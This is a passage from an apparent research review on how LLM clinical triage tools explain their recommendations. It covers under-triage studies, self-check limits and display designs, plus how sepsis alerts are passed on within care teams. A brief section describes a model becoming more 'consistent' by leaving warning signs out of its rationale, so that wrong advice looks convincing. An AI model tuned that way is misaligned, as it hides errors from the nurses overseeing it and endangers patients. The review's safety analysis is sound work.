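The same researchers then replicated the original test more closely and got a different result. They gave six models one variant of each of the 60 vignettes. They also had a language model rewrite the vignettes in a patient's style, and a clinician checked the rewrites. This table shows how many responses recommended the emergency department for each emergency patient.

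| Vignette | ChatGPT Health, all 16 variants | Six models, original prompt | Six models, patient's style, free text | Six models, patient's style, one letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 11 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 3 or 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, with test results | 3 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 7 or 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
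| Asthma, symptoms only | 1 of 16 | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Under-triaged overall | 52% | 17% | 50% | 21% |

(Where a cell has two figures, the two language models that coded the free-text answers disagreed.)

Free text made the results look worse here. But all the free-text answers that were counted as under-triage recommended seeing a doctor within 48 hours, and in practice most of them meant the same day. Of the 48 free-text answers to the emergency vignettes, 34 made emergency care conditional on information the model didn't have. For the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis, the typical advice was to check his glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or he couldn't check. The coding models recorded this as a C because their instructions were to record the main recommendation and ignore the conditions. A clinician who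 reviewed two of these answers considered both safe and thought C was the appropriate level.

A nurse on the telephone would ask for the glucose reading before deciding. A test with only one message ends before that question can be answered, whether the required response is a single letter or a paragraph.

Across all 60 vignettes, the formats differed much less, with 78.7% to 84.4% of answers in the acceptable range. Fraile Navarro and colleagues have withdrawn their earlier general claim that natural conversation restores the models' performance. They also acknowledge that each format produced a new response, so their design can't distinguish a change in the advice from a change in how someone scored it.

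The format objection accounts for the mismatched asthma explanations less well than for the headline rate. Given the original prompt, all six models sent the asthma patient with test results to the emergency department every time. ChatGPT Health did so in only three of 16 variants, and on the one variant that both studies used, it recommended seeing a doctor within 48 hours. The forced letter alone therefore can't account for this failure. The text of the quoted explanation also supported waiting, so it was consistent with the letter. The model behind ChatGPT Health at the time, a version of GPT-5 mini, may have been weaker than the others.

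In every format, no more than four of 12 responses sent the asthma patient with only symptoms to the emergency department. Either all the models are wrong or the reference answer is too strict. The clinician who checked the second study didn't think the emergency department was the only defensible choice for someone who could still speak in full sentences. Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay care for the under-triaged patients, but they cite rising carbon dioxide and acid in the blood, which nobody had measured in the patients with only symptoms.

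### Where in the model the format matters

Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, examined the internal activity of three small open models to look for the source of the format effect. They trained a simple classifier to tell from this activity whether a case might need emergency care, and scored it on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The classifier scored at least 0.95 in both formats while a model was processing the patient's description, but its score fell to 0.87, 0.84 and 0.53 for the three models just before they chose a letter.

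The researchers conclude that the format probably matters more when a model selects its answer than when it processes the case. That would help explain how a model can mention a danger in its text and then choose a lower level. But the classifier's score fell about as far before free-text answers, to 0.88, 0.80 and 0.49, so the fall doesn't explain why the two formats gave different results.

Compared with multiple choice, free text raised one model's accuracy by about 17 percentage points and lowered that of the other two by 10 and 7, although the 7-point drop could easily be due to chance. Answers that changed usually moved by only one level. For the model that did better in free text, randomly changing which letter stood for which level raised multiple-choice accuracy from 55% to about 70%, so the layout of the options caused much of its lower accuracy in that format.

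These findings are correlations from 60 cases. When the researchers altered the internal features they had linked to the format in that model, at most two of its 60 answers changed. None of the three models was the one behind ChatGPT Health.

### Scoring the warning signs and the triage level separately

To count mismatches, researchers have to record whether each response recognised the danger and whether it recommended the right level of care. Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) come close to this in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*. They put 150 respiratory questions to three consumer chatbots in July 2026, and respiratory physicians scored the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. A third of the questions described patients who needed immediate emergency care.

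| High-risk questions (50 per model) | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised every essential warning sign | 44 | 39 | 34 |
| Recommended an acceptable level of care | 42 | 36 | 31 |
| Under-triaged the patient | 4 | 8 | 11 |

All three models identified the warning signs slightly more often than they recommended an acceptable level of care. If these counts are right, at least two of ChatGPT-5.5's answers and at least three from each of the other models identified every warning sign but did not recommend an acceptable level of care.

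Xiao and colleagues report missed warning signs and under-triage separately and don't show how often they occurred together. ChatGPT-5.5 missed at least one warning sign in six answers and under-triaged the patient in four, so all four under-triaged answers may also have missed a warning sign. The same is possible for the other two models, so perhaps no answer recognised every danger and then under-triaged the patient.

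The counts also don't add up. Of ChatGPT-5.5's 50 answers for these patients, 42 were acceptable and four were under-triaged, which leaves four unaccounted for. None of the four could be over-triaged, because the patients already belonged at the most urgent level. At most two could be missing a recommendation, because only two of the model's 150 answers gave none. The figures for the other two models have a similar gap.

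The study's main outcome makes mismatches between explanation and recommendation harder to see. An answer counted as clinically acceptable only if it was accurate and safe, recognised every essential warning sign and didn't recommend too low a level of care. An answer that describes the danger but advises waiting therefore fails in the same way as one that never mentions it. The difference matters to a care team because readers have a chance of catching the error only if the answer mentions the warning sign.

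Researchers also score mixed answers by different rules. For conditional advice, Xiao and colleagues used the level that applied to the symptoms in the question. The coders in the ChatGPT Health replication recorded the main recommendation, while *CARE-Bench* records the more urgent one. If an answer recommends both a clinic visit tomorrow and the emergency department now for the same symptoms, one study could count it as under-triage and another as correct.

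### Whether a model can check itself

One way to catch an error is to ask the same question twice and compare the answers. Xiao and colleagues did this in separate conversations about ten days apart. The two answers would have led the patient to the same action in 94.0% of pairs for ChatGPT-5.5, 89.3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 84.7% for Grok 4.1. Outright contradictions were rare, occurring in one, three and five pairs respectively. But the researchers point out that two answers can agree and both be unsafe. ChatGPT Health was wrong in 28 of its 32 responses about asthma, so asking again would usually have produced the same mistake.

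Running a case more than once probably works better when the recommendation is unstable. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), which compares models' triage advice with that of physicians, found that even strong models changed their recommendations when the patient's text varied in clinically irrelevant ways. A tool could rephrase the case, run it again and send the patient to a nurse if the recommended triage level changed.

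Another approach is to have the model review its own rationale. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested this across 491 concepts from medicine, finance and general reasoning by asking each of ten models to produce something with a stated property, then asking the same model whether its output had that property. In one test, the model wrote a correct answer with a deliberately flawed rationale and later judged the pair. Agreement averaged 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4o scored 1.00 and GPT-5 about 0.

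Mancoridis and Hitzig compared each model's self-consistency score with how often it repeated clinical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. The more self-consistent models repeated more of the mistakes, even after the researchers accounted for differences in benchmark performance. This association across ten models doesn't show that consistency causes errors. But a model that applies the same wrong idea when it writes and when it reviews won't catch the resulting error, so a hospital shouldn't treat such a self-check as a second opinion.

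A model's stated confidence may not help care teams catch its errors. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), each chatbot gave a triage level, a rationale and a confidence rating for 112 psychiatric vignettes. The chatbots rated their confidence as high in 95.6% of responses, including all 23 in which they under-triaged an emergency, so reviewing only the low-confidence responses would have missed all 23.

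### Using mismatches to choose cases for review

Mismatches between a tool's explanation and its recommendation could give a hospital a better way to choose cases for review. Suppose a tool recommends that 1,000 patients wait and is wrong about 50 of them. These numbers are invented, but a 5% error rate is plausible. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found under-triage rates from 2% to 17.2%, although the studies defined under-triage differently.

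Suppose also that a warning sign appears in the rationale for 60% of the wrong recommendations and 10% of the right ones, and that a nurse reviews every case with a warning sign.

| | Warning sign in the rationale | No warning sign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait" was wrong | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| "Wait" was right | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

If the nurse reviews the 125 flagged cases, she will find 30 errors and miss the 20 in unflagged cases. About one flagged case in four is an error, compared with one case in 20 overall. If she reviewed 125 cases at random, she would find about six errors. The flag would therefore help her find roughly five times as many errors in the same number of reviews, though 95 of those reviews would change nothing.

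The 20 missed patients have explanations that fit the recommendation, so nothing on the screen looks wrong. When the explanation and recommendation fit, the chance that a patient is wrongly told to wait is about 2%, which is lower than before but far from zero. Staff who know that the system flags suspicious cases might look less carefully at the rest and miss errors they would otherwise have caught.

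The example also assumes that the nurse recognises every error she reviews. If she recognised only two thirds of them, she would correct 20, and 30 patients would still wait.

The result depends heavily on how often warning signs appear in rationales for correct recommendations. A careful rationale for waiting may mention some chest tightness and explain why it isn't worrying. If warning signs appeared in 30% of these rationales instead of 10%, the nurse would have to review 315 cases to find the same 30 errors. A program that only searched for alarming words would also flag safety-netting advice, such as telling the patient to call an ambulance if her lips turn blue.

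Someone also has to decide what counts as a warning sign. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) describes using two language models to pick out worrying phrases from conversations between triage nurses and patients. The phrases fall into categories that range from an immediate need for lifesaving treatment to vague symptoms such as intermittent dizziness. Flagging only the most serious phrases would mean fewer reviews, but vague symptoms may be the only clue to an atypical emergency.

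That study mainly found that models rely too much on the patient's opening complaint and fail to integrate later evidence. This may explain some mismatches, since the later evidence could appear in the written rationale without having much effect on the recommended level.

A hospital would need to test a flag on its own patients, because test sets can contain far more emergencies than an ordinary telephone line receives. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, 25 of 50 vignettes needed the emergency department immediately. If half of the 1,000 "wait" recommendations in the example were wrong, 86% of those flagged by the same warning signs would be errors, instead of 24%.

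Developers could also make the flag less useful by trying to improve the explanations. A model can become more consistent either by recommending the emergency department when its explanation includes a warning sign, or by leaving the sign out. Both changes would raise its score on a consistency scale like the one in *TRIAGE*. If the second change meant that warning signs appeared in only 20% of the wrong cases, the review would find 10 errors and miss 40, and the screens would look more convincing.

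### What clinicians might do with a mismatch

An explanation that doesn't match the recommendation could lead a clinician to reconsider the case. In the interviews with Australian intensive care staff, conflicting explanations made clinicians examine the tool's output more critically. In the CORA study, physicians usually kept their own correct answer when no citation seemed to support the tool's wrong one. However, a citation that fails to support an answer is weaker than evidence against it.

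A mismatch between the explanation and the recommendation could also reduce the clinician's trust in the tool, whether or not the recommendation was right. In the example, 95 of the 125 flagged recommendations were correct. A nurse who repeatedly found nothing wrong might stop taking the flags seriously, or she might conclude that the tool doesn't make sense and ignore its next correct recommendation.

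A nurse might also downgrade a patient whom the tool had rated correctly if the tool recommends the emergency department but its rationale describes only mild symptoms. Under-triage usually does more harm than over-triage, so it is safer to keep the more urgent pathway until someone has checked the patient.

The clinician might also miss the conflict. In the ChatGPT Health example, the warning sign came with a fluent reason to disregard it, and a hurried reader may look only at the recommended level of care. Errors in GPT-4's step-by-step explanations, for instance, made little difference to the American radiologists when its diagnosis was right.

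In live use, clinicians don't reliably catch harmful advice. Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, cite a study of a language model in 16 Kenyan primary care clinics. The tool gave harmful recommendations in 7.8% of encounters, and clinicians fully or partly adopted the advice in 59% of those. Follow-up found no resulting harm to patients. Sivanathan and colleagues, several of whom work at the company Atman Labs, argue that such models aren't ready to triage patients autonomously. They don't say whether any explanation conflicted with the harmful advice.

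We know of no experiment that deliberately gives clinicians a rationale that contradicts the tool's triage recommendation, so we can't say how often a nurse would reopen the case, lose trust in the tool or miss the conflict. Researchers could randomly assign nurses to see the same recommendation with a matching rationale, a mismatched one or none, and record their decisions and how long they took. The recommendation would need to be correct in some of the mismatched cases. Otherwise, a nurse who rejected every mismatched recommendation would appear to have perfect judgement.

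## Displays that set out the case for more than one care pathway

A designer can also choose to show conflicting reasons, each labelled with the pathway it supports. This makes most sense when the facts fit two pathways. Suppose the woman with asthma can speak in full sentences when she calls the advice line. Her inhaler gives some relief, but each dose helps for less time than the one before. The tool favours a clinic visit tomorrow. The nurse might see any of the following displays.

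| Display | What the nurse reads |
|---|---|
| Ordinary explanation | "Clinic visit tomorrow. Full sentences, some relief from inhaler." |
| Contrastive explanation | "Clinic visit tomorrow and not the emergency department, because she can finish a sentence and the inhaler still helps." |
| Dissenting explanation | The ordinary explanation, followed by: "A second model disagrees. Relief is getting shorter, so the attack may be worsening. Emergency department tonight." |
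| Evidence for and against | "Clinic visit tomorrow. *For:* full sentences, some relief. *Against:* wheezing all day, relief getting shorter." The emergency department has its own two lists, and the tool recommends neither. |
| Own judgement first | "Which pathway would you choose?" The recommendation appears after she answers. |
| Prompt for a reason | "You have chosen a clinic visit. Why is it safe to wait overnight?" |
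| Uncertainty band | "Chance of needing hospital treatment by morning: 12% (range 5% to 28%)." |

The contrastive explanation names two pathways but gives reasons for only one. A nurse who suspects that the woman should go to hospital learns why the tool recommended the other pathway, but gets no help in working out whether her suspicion is right.

### Evidence for and against each option

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) makes this objection to contrastive explanations and proposes an alternative called evaluative AI. The software filters out unlikely options but usually doesn't recommend any of those that remain. The user picks an option, likely or not, and the software shows the evidence for and against it. In Miller's example, a skin lesion has seven possible diagnoses and the screen highlights three. For one of these, basal cell carcinoma, the lesion's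 position, colour, scarring and bleeding count in favour, while its asymmetric shape, itching and recent colour change count against. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool of this kind for skin images.

Miller argues that this kind of display suits experts because they form a hunch and then test it. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did little better. The trainees who made the best decisions jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. If triage nurses are similar, the most useful part of the display is probably the list of evidence against the pathway they already prefer.

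Triage doesn't fit Miller's criteria well, though. He recommends evaluative AI for important decisions that come up rarely and leave time to explore. Triage decisions are important, but a nurse makes them all day and often has only minutes for each. Miller also expects the approach to take more mental effort, and he accepts that people who ignore recommendations may ignore evidence too.

Two experiments outside medicine reached different conclusions. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, found that showing people evidence for and against each option made them more accurate and less reliant on the tool than giving them a recommendation did, but they also rejected good advice slightly more often. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no improvement among 375 lay people who estimated the chance that a person earned more than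 the median income. Their estimates were scored by average squared error, so lower is better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25.

| What participants saw | Score | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence behind two buttons (evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 52 |

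The differences in score could easily be due to chance, but the evidence slowed people down. Only 63% of the evaluative AI group opened both lists every time. Differences in design may partly explain why the studies disagree. Kornowicz's participants had to weigh 20 facts about each person and click to see any evidence. Those in the earlier experiment judged house prices from six facts, with some of the evidence already on the screen. Kornowicz's model was also not much better than the unaided participants, so they had little to learn from it.

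### Several options without the arguments

Some of the researchers from the earlier think-aloud study of sepsis treatment have since tested displays that show several options. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 228 American critical care physicians to one of three displays. The cases were deliberately difficult, and the tool's advice on them was often poor. Five experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand, and the researchers counted how often physicians chose a top-rated one.

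| Display | Physicians chose a top-rated treatment | Expected result if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians given a single recommendation did best, although the researchers had expected several options to protect physicians better from bad advice. Only the single-recommendation group's lead over the "avoid" group was statistically significant. None of the three groups differed significantly from physicians working without AI.

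Physicians often improved on a poor recommendation by choosing a treatment one step away from it, for example by following the advice on fluids but not on vasopressors. When the display gave several options to consider, they chose one of those options more often than unaided physicians did, whether the options were good or poor. When the "avoid" display wrongly warned against good treatments, physicians chose them only 4.1% of the time, compared with 15.5% without AI.

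Many physicians disliked the less direct displays. In written comments, 23 said they would rather see what to do than what to avoid. Six were confused or uncomfortable when the tool suggested very different treatments, and one found it "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence". These cases offered 14 to 16 treatments each. Triage has fewer possible answers, so two pathways side by side might be easier to handle. The experiment didn't test a written case for and against each option, so it is stronger evidence against long menus than against evaluative AI.

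The number of options shown can influence a decision. Altinger, Maher and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, asked 402 American physicians whether to keep a patient's current plan or switch to an alternative. The physicians switched in 44% of decisions when the screen offered one alternative and 62% when it offered two or more. All the options were reasonable, so the study measured influence rather than accuracy. An older experiment by Redelmeier and Shafir found that a second alternative made physicians less likely to switch. Until someone explains the difference, designers should probably be careful about splitting a pathway into several entries. A screen that lists "clinic tomorrow", "clinic this week" and "emergency department tonight" might make waiting look like the normal choice.

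A tool can also summarise the patient's findings without suggesting any pathway. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) compared such summaries with recommendations for time-critical emergencies. Participants had fewer concerns about the summaries, which they used to review findings that were hard to keep track of during a resuscitation. A senior surgeon found it "discomfiting" when a recommendation differed from their own decision, and a surgical trainee said they might be afraid to go against the AI.

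### A model that argues for both outcomes

*TRIAGE* has the model write both sides before it estimates the risk, whereas the displays so far present both sides to the reader. It predicts whether patients in intensive care will die in hospital or, in one dataset, whether a patient will develop sepsis within six hours. Despite its name, it doesn't assign urgency levels.

The researchers had found that ordinary language models gave risk estimates closer to 0% or 100% when they explained their reasoning first, and they wanted to fix this. For one model tested on 3,228 patients, the lowest confidence in any answer was 99.98%. Its written reasoning often ended with a verdict such as "this patient is likely to die", and the estimate repeated that verdict. A hospital can't use such estimates to decide which of two patients is at greater risk.

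*TRIAGE* works in three steps:

1. The model writes the evidence in the patient's record that supports survival.
2. It writes the evidence that supports death.
3. It goes straight to a one-symbol answer, without a summary or verdict, and the software reads the risk from the probabilities the model gives to the two possible symbols.

The software runs the model twice, once with the two cases in each order, and averages the results. To train the model, the researchers had a stronger model argue separately for each outcome using only facts in the record. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for predicting a higher risk for patients who died than for those who survived.

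Across five datasets, *TRIAGE* averaged 57.4 on a 100-point measure of how well a model picks out the few patients who have the bad outcome. The best conventional model averaged 55.5, and the best rival that used a language model averaged 49.1. On a more common measure of ranking, *TRIAGE* barely beat the conventional models, at 87.3 to 87.0. The larger gain was in calibration, or how closely predicted risks match what happens. The two differed by about 4 percentage points on average for *TRIAGE*, compared with 22 for the language-model rival.

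Arguing both sides seems to have helped. Before reinforcement learning, the two-sided version scored 56.4 on one dataset, compared with 53.4 for a version that gave no reasons and 43.1 for a version trained to argue only for the correct outcome. The explanations also passed a removal test, in which erasing the measurements that an explanation cited changed the predictions much more than erasing the same number chosen at random.

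Two clinicians rated four kinds of explanation for 30 past patients on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Explanation | Consistency with prediction | Medical correctness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TRIAGE*, both outcomes | 4.55 | 4.35 | 4.55 |
| One-sided version | 4.43 | 4.32 | 3.93 |
| GPT-5.1, without special training | 4.72 | 4.60 | 4.73 |
| Feature attribution put into words | 3.28 | 3.43 | 2.48 |
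| *Agreement between the clinicians (1 is perfect)* | *0.35* | *0.11* | *0.61* |

The clinicians found the two-sided explanations more helpful than the one-sided ones, but only one clinician showed a clear preference. Their agreement on medical correctness was very low, partly because one clinician gave the top mark to 87.5% of the explanations, which left little variation in that clinician's scores. The correctness scores are therefore weak evidence that the explanations were medically sound.

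GPT-5.1's explanations scored highest on all three criteria, but its predictions on the same dataset scored 49.3, well below *TRIAGE*'s 59.0. A hospital that chose between the two tools by which explanations clinicians preferred could easily pick the one with worse predictions. The clinicians also didn't use the explanations to make decisions, so the ratings can't show whether reading both sides would improve care.

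### Arguments that rule out the alternatives

Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025), in *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, tested arguments about competing diagnoses with eight physicians at two German hospitals. The ten cases were real patients who had briefly lost consciousness. The cause could be an epileptic seizure, a faint or a psychogenic seizure, which looks like epilepsy but isn't. The physicians first gave their own diagnosis and reasons. They then rated three kinds of argument, each built from a template:

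- **attribution:** two findings make this diagnosis the most likely;
- **counterfactual:** with different findings, the diagnosis would have been one of the other two;
- **exclusion:** certain findings make each of the other diagnoses unlikely.

Physicians found the attribution arguments the easiest to understand and the most plausible. They rarely said they would use any of the three types of argument to explain a case to a colleague. This is odd, because they had often ruled out other diagnoses in their own explanations, just as the exclusion arguments did. In interviews, they said they had no information about how reliable the tool was or how uncertain its prediction. They also disliked getting the same types of argument for every case, however simple or ambiguous.

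The attribution arguments had an advantage. If the model's most important findings weren't on the experts' list of relevant findings, the researchers replaced them with less important ones from the list, which would make an argument more plausible but less faithful to the model. The cases were also fairly easy, since all the physicians agreed on the correct diagnosis in eight of the ten. None of the three arguments gave reasons against the tool's own diagnosis. The exclusion argument was the closest to "why urgent and not emergency", but like other contrastive explanations, it only supported the tool's answer.

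### Slowing the reader down

Another approach is to make the nurse think before she accepts a recommendation. Miller summarises experiments by Buçinca and colleagues on "cognitive forcing", which included making people decide before they saw the AI's answer. The participants were members of the public doing a general task. Cognitive forcing slightly reduced their reliance on wrong advice but didn't significantly improve their overall performance, and they liked these designs least. People may like the idea of being questioned more than the experience. When Miller asked an audience to choose between an adviser who gives answers and one who questions their ideas, all but three of more than 100 people chose the questioner.

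Clinicians who make a judgment before seeing AI advice still change their minds. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), five junior specialists made a diagnosis and then saw an AI's suggestions. They corrected between 35.4% and 47.2% of their wrong diagnoses, but sometimes abandoned correct ones. The CORA physicians, who also answered first, corrected 51%. To show that the order itself helps, researchers would need to compare these physicians with others who saw the advice immediately.

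*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2025) reports an 18-month Norwegian study of the development of a tool that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. The developers used the judge-first order to limit the tool's effect on care, so clinicians could see its prediction only after they had decided on treatment. The researchers found that clinicians trusted the tool once a simple graph let them check its prediction against their own assessment, and that they didn't need a detailed account of how the model worked. But only three clinicians and nine infants took part in the testing, and the clinicians had specialist skills that a call handler lacks.

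Prompting the nurse for a reason can influence which pathway she chooses. If she has to give a reason only when she overrides the tool, accepting its recommendation becomes quicker. If she has to give one only when she chooses the less urgent pathway, she must justify the choice that would be more dangerous if it were wrong. In a busy department, many nurses could soon respond to either prompt with just "clinical judgement".

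An uncertainty band takes less effort to read. Suppose a tool suggests level 2 for any risk above 15%, and it estimates the woman's risk at 18%. If it also showed a range of 8% to 33%, the nurse could see that her risk might be on either side of the cutoff. The range is useful only if the tool's risk estimates are well calibrated, and the tests reported in *TRIAGE* suggest that a language model's estimates may not be, especially when it writes an explanation before giving the estimate.

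Besides their short list of factors, uncertainty band and override prompt for general practice, Alamoudi and colleagues propose consistent explanations for nearly identical patients and safety-netting advice that matches the explanation. For instance, if the reason for waiting is that the inhaler still helps, the advice should tell the woman to call back if it stops helping. These proposals are sensible, but they do not come from a trial. None of the 22 studies of AI-supported triage in a review they cite used real patient data from primary care.

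### A good case for the wrong pathway

A persuasive argument can mislead the nurse whichever pathway it supports. *TRIAGE* presents a case for both survival and death for every patient, so one of them always supports an outcome that doesn't happen. The CORA physicians often abandoned their own correct answer when a citation seemed to support the tool's wrong one. A well-written case for the wrong pathway could have a similar effect.

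*Dissenting Explanations* (2023) proposes showing people an argument against the AI's prediction alongside the usual explanation, in the hope that they will follow wrong predictions less often without becoming less accurate overall. In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) imagine several models debating the options under formal rules, but so far this is a research agenda.

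Whether dissent improves accuracy depends on how often the tool is wrong. In the earlier example, a tool recommends that 1,000 patients wait and is wrong about 50 of them. Suppose the nurse would otherwise follow every recommendation, but a second model now generates an argument for the emergency department each time. If the argument persuades her in 40% of the cases where the tool is wrong and 4% of those where it is right, she correctly sends 20 patients to the emergency department and sends 38 others there unnecessarily. The argument is ten times as persuasive when it is correct, but her mistakes rise from 50 to 68. To break even, it would have to be 19 times as persuasive, because the tool is right 19 times as often as it is wrong.

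Many hospitals would still accept 38 unnecessary visits to catch 20 patients who couldn't safely wait. They would be much less willing to accept a second model whose arguments led nurses not to send patients to hospital. A designer could therefore show the second model's disagreement only when it favors the more urgent pathway. It would also help to show when the case for a pathway is weak, which a screen that always lists three reasons for each pathway would hide. In generating its training examples, *TRIAGE* required the stronger model to leave a case blank if nothing in the record supported it.

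The second argument also takes time to read. In Kornowicz's experiment, the groups shown evidence spent 10 to 16 seconds longer on each decision than those shown only a recommendation. At 15 extra seconds per patient, a nurse who triages 60 patients in a shift would spend an extra 15 minutes on decisions, and patients would wait longer. Showing both sides only for borderline patients would save most of that time, provided the tool can tell which patients are borderline.

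## How an explanation passes between members of a care team

In most experiments so far, the person who read the explanation also made the decision. In a hospital, these are often different people. A nurse may see the tool's screen while the physician who can order treatment only hears about it by phone, so the physician learns just the parts of the explanation that the nurse repeats.

### One alert and four people

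Suppose the woman with asthma has reached a hospital that also uses a sepsis detection tool. Her pulse and breathing are fast. Sepsis can cause both, but so can an asthma attack, and repeated doses of a reliever inhaler can also raise the pulse. The tool flags her, and the alert passes through four people.

| Person | What reaches them | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse watching the sepsis tool | "High risk of sepsis. Main factors: heart rate 112, breathing rate 26." | Phones the physician: "She's come up as high risk for sepsis." |
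| Emergency physician | The phone call | Orders blood cultures to be safe and writes "possible sepsis" |
| Junior doctor on the next shift | The note and the order | Tells the ward: "Asthma and sepsis, cultures pending." |
| Ward nurse | The spoken handover | Enters "sepsis" on the patient's problem list |

Each person passed on a fairly reasonable summary, but the first phone call left out the two factors, the physician's note left out the tool, and the shift handover left out the word "possible". Sepsis is now presented as the patient's problem, and nothing in the record shows that software first flagged it. If the ward nurse could see that the concern began with a pulse of 112, she might ask about the inhaler.

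Doctors and nurses dropped qualifiers at handover long before they had AI. When an entry in the notes comes from an AI tool, a later reader may also mistake it for a clinician's own diagnosis, and may then treat the tool's next alert as confirmation. No study appears to have traced a tool's reason through a patient's notes in this way, so nobody knows how often this happens. Researchers have studied the first step, the nurse's call to the physician, in hospitals that use sepsis tools.

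### Sepsis Watch and the telephone call

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina introduced a tool called Sepsis Watch in its emergency department in the late 2010s. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019), written by members of the team that built the tool, describes how it worked. Every hour, a deep learning model estimated each patient's risk of developing sepsis. A tablet showed patients with a risk score above 60% in red and patients who already met the criteria for sepsis in black.

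A nurse from the rapid response team, which normally attends patients who suddenly get worse, used the tablet to monitor the department remotely. She read the charts of patients marked red or black and phoned the attending physician about each one. The physician, who did not see the screen, decided whether to treat for sepsis.

The team chose a nurse because an earlier pop-up alert had failed. It had fired more than 100 times a day for some patients, and staff had cancelled 86% of the notifications. According to *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, this experience suggested that frontline staff, who were tired of alerts, might be the wrong people to receive them.

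The team that built Sepsis Watch chose not to give reasons for its scores. American regulations promote the same treatment for sepsis whatever its cause, and experts often disagree about which patients have it. The team also thought that users couldn't reliably understand how such a model's inputs relate to its output. Sendak and colleagues compare the model to a laboratory test, which doctors use without knowing exactly how it works, provided they know how often it is wrong. About one in five patients flagged at the red threshold had sepsis.

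The risk score is like a blood test in some ways, but a blood test gives the physician a new measurement, while the score only combined facts that were already in the chart, so it is natural to ask which of those facts mattered.

The team gave staff information about the tool as a whole instead of reasons for individual scores. A one-page "Model Facts" sheet, based partly on drug labels, described what the model predicted and how it had performed. It included warnings that the model gave no rationale for high scores and that staff should not use it in intensive care without further evaluation. The team also presented the model's successes and failures at staff meetings. Even so, Sendak and colleagues think staff may have trusted the model too much at first and adjusted later.

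### What the nurse said to the physician

*Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) draws on interviews its first author conducted in early 2019 with eight of the rapid response nurses and seven emergency physicians. Four of the 15 had helped design the programme.

One nurse described a typical call. She would tell the physician that a patient had come up as high risk, mention the cough that had brought him in and the tests and antibiotics already ordered, and ask whether the physician was thinking of sepsis. She included these details to show that she had read the chart before calling.

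The physician got an explanation, but the nurse had put it together herself. The cough might have had nothing to do with the model's score. In the terms used earlier, her account was plausible, but neither of them could tell whether it was faithful. It was still useful because it consisted of facts about the patient that a trained person had just checked.

Some physicians asked why a patient was high risk when the patient didn't look septic. One nurse said she could only report the colour, because she didn't know exactly why the app had assigned it. Nurses were also uncomfortable calling about patients with little information in their charts, and often waited for more to appear. This delay shortened the early warning the model was meant to provide. A list of the main factors behind the colour might have let them call sooner, although it might also have made a false alarm more convincing.

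After a call, the attending physician still had to pass the news on to the junior doctor and the bedside nurse, and one attending said that tracking them both down would be burdensome. Another found the calls disruptive, especially when they contained nothing new. The hospital later stopped requiring a call when physicians had clearly ruled out sepsis or started treatment. It also gave nurses more space in the app for written comments, which could help pass on a reason at handover if the next person reads them.

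Physicians who didn't believe an alert sometimes acted on it anyway. They reported watching the patient more closely or ordering tests sooner.

### TREWS and later sepsis tools

Johns Hopkins developed another early tool, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports interviews with 20 clinicians who used it at a 285-bed community hospital in 2018 and 2019. TREWS had replaced a rule-based alert that appeared when a patient met at least two criteria for a body-wide inflammatory response and one for organ dysfunction. Anyone who knew that rule could explain an alert in a sentence. A learned model has no such rule for a nurse to read out over the telephone, so someone has to summarize why the alert appeared, and the summary may leave out an important factor.

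Clinicians seem to have fitted such tools into the existing division of labour. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, a review of staff views, reports that nurses and physicians saw machine learning systems as supporting partners and left the final decision to the clinician. They thought their own advantages over the systems were experience, intuition and what they could see at the bedside.

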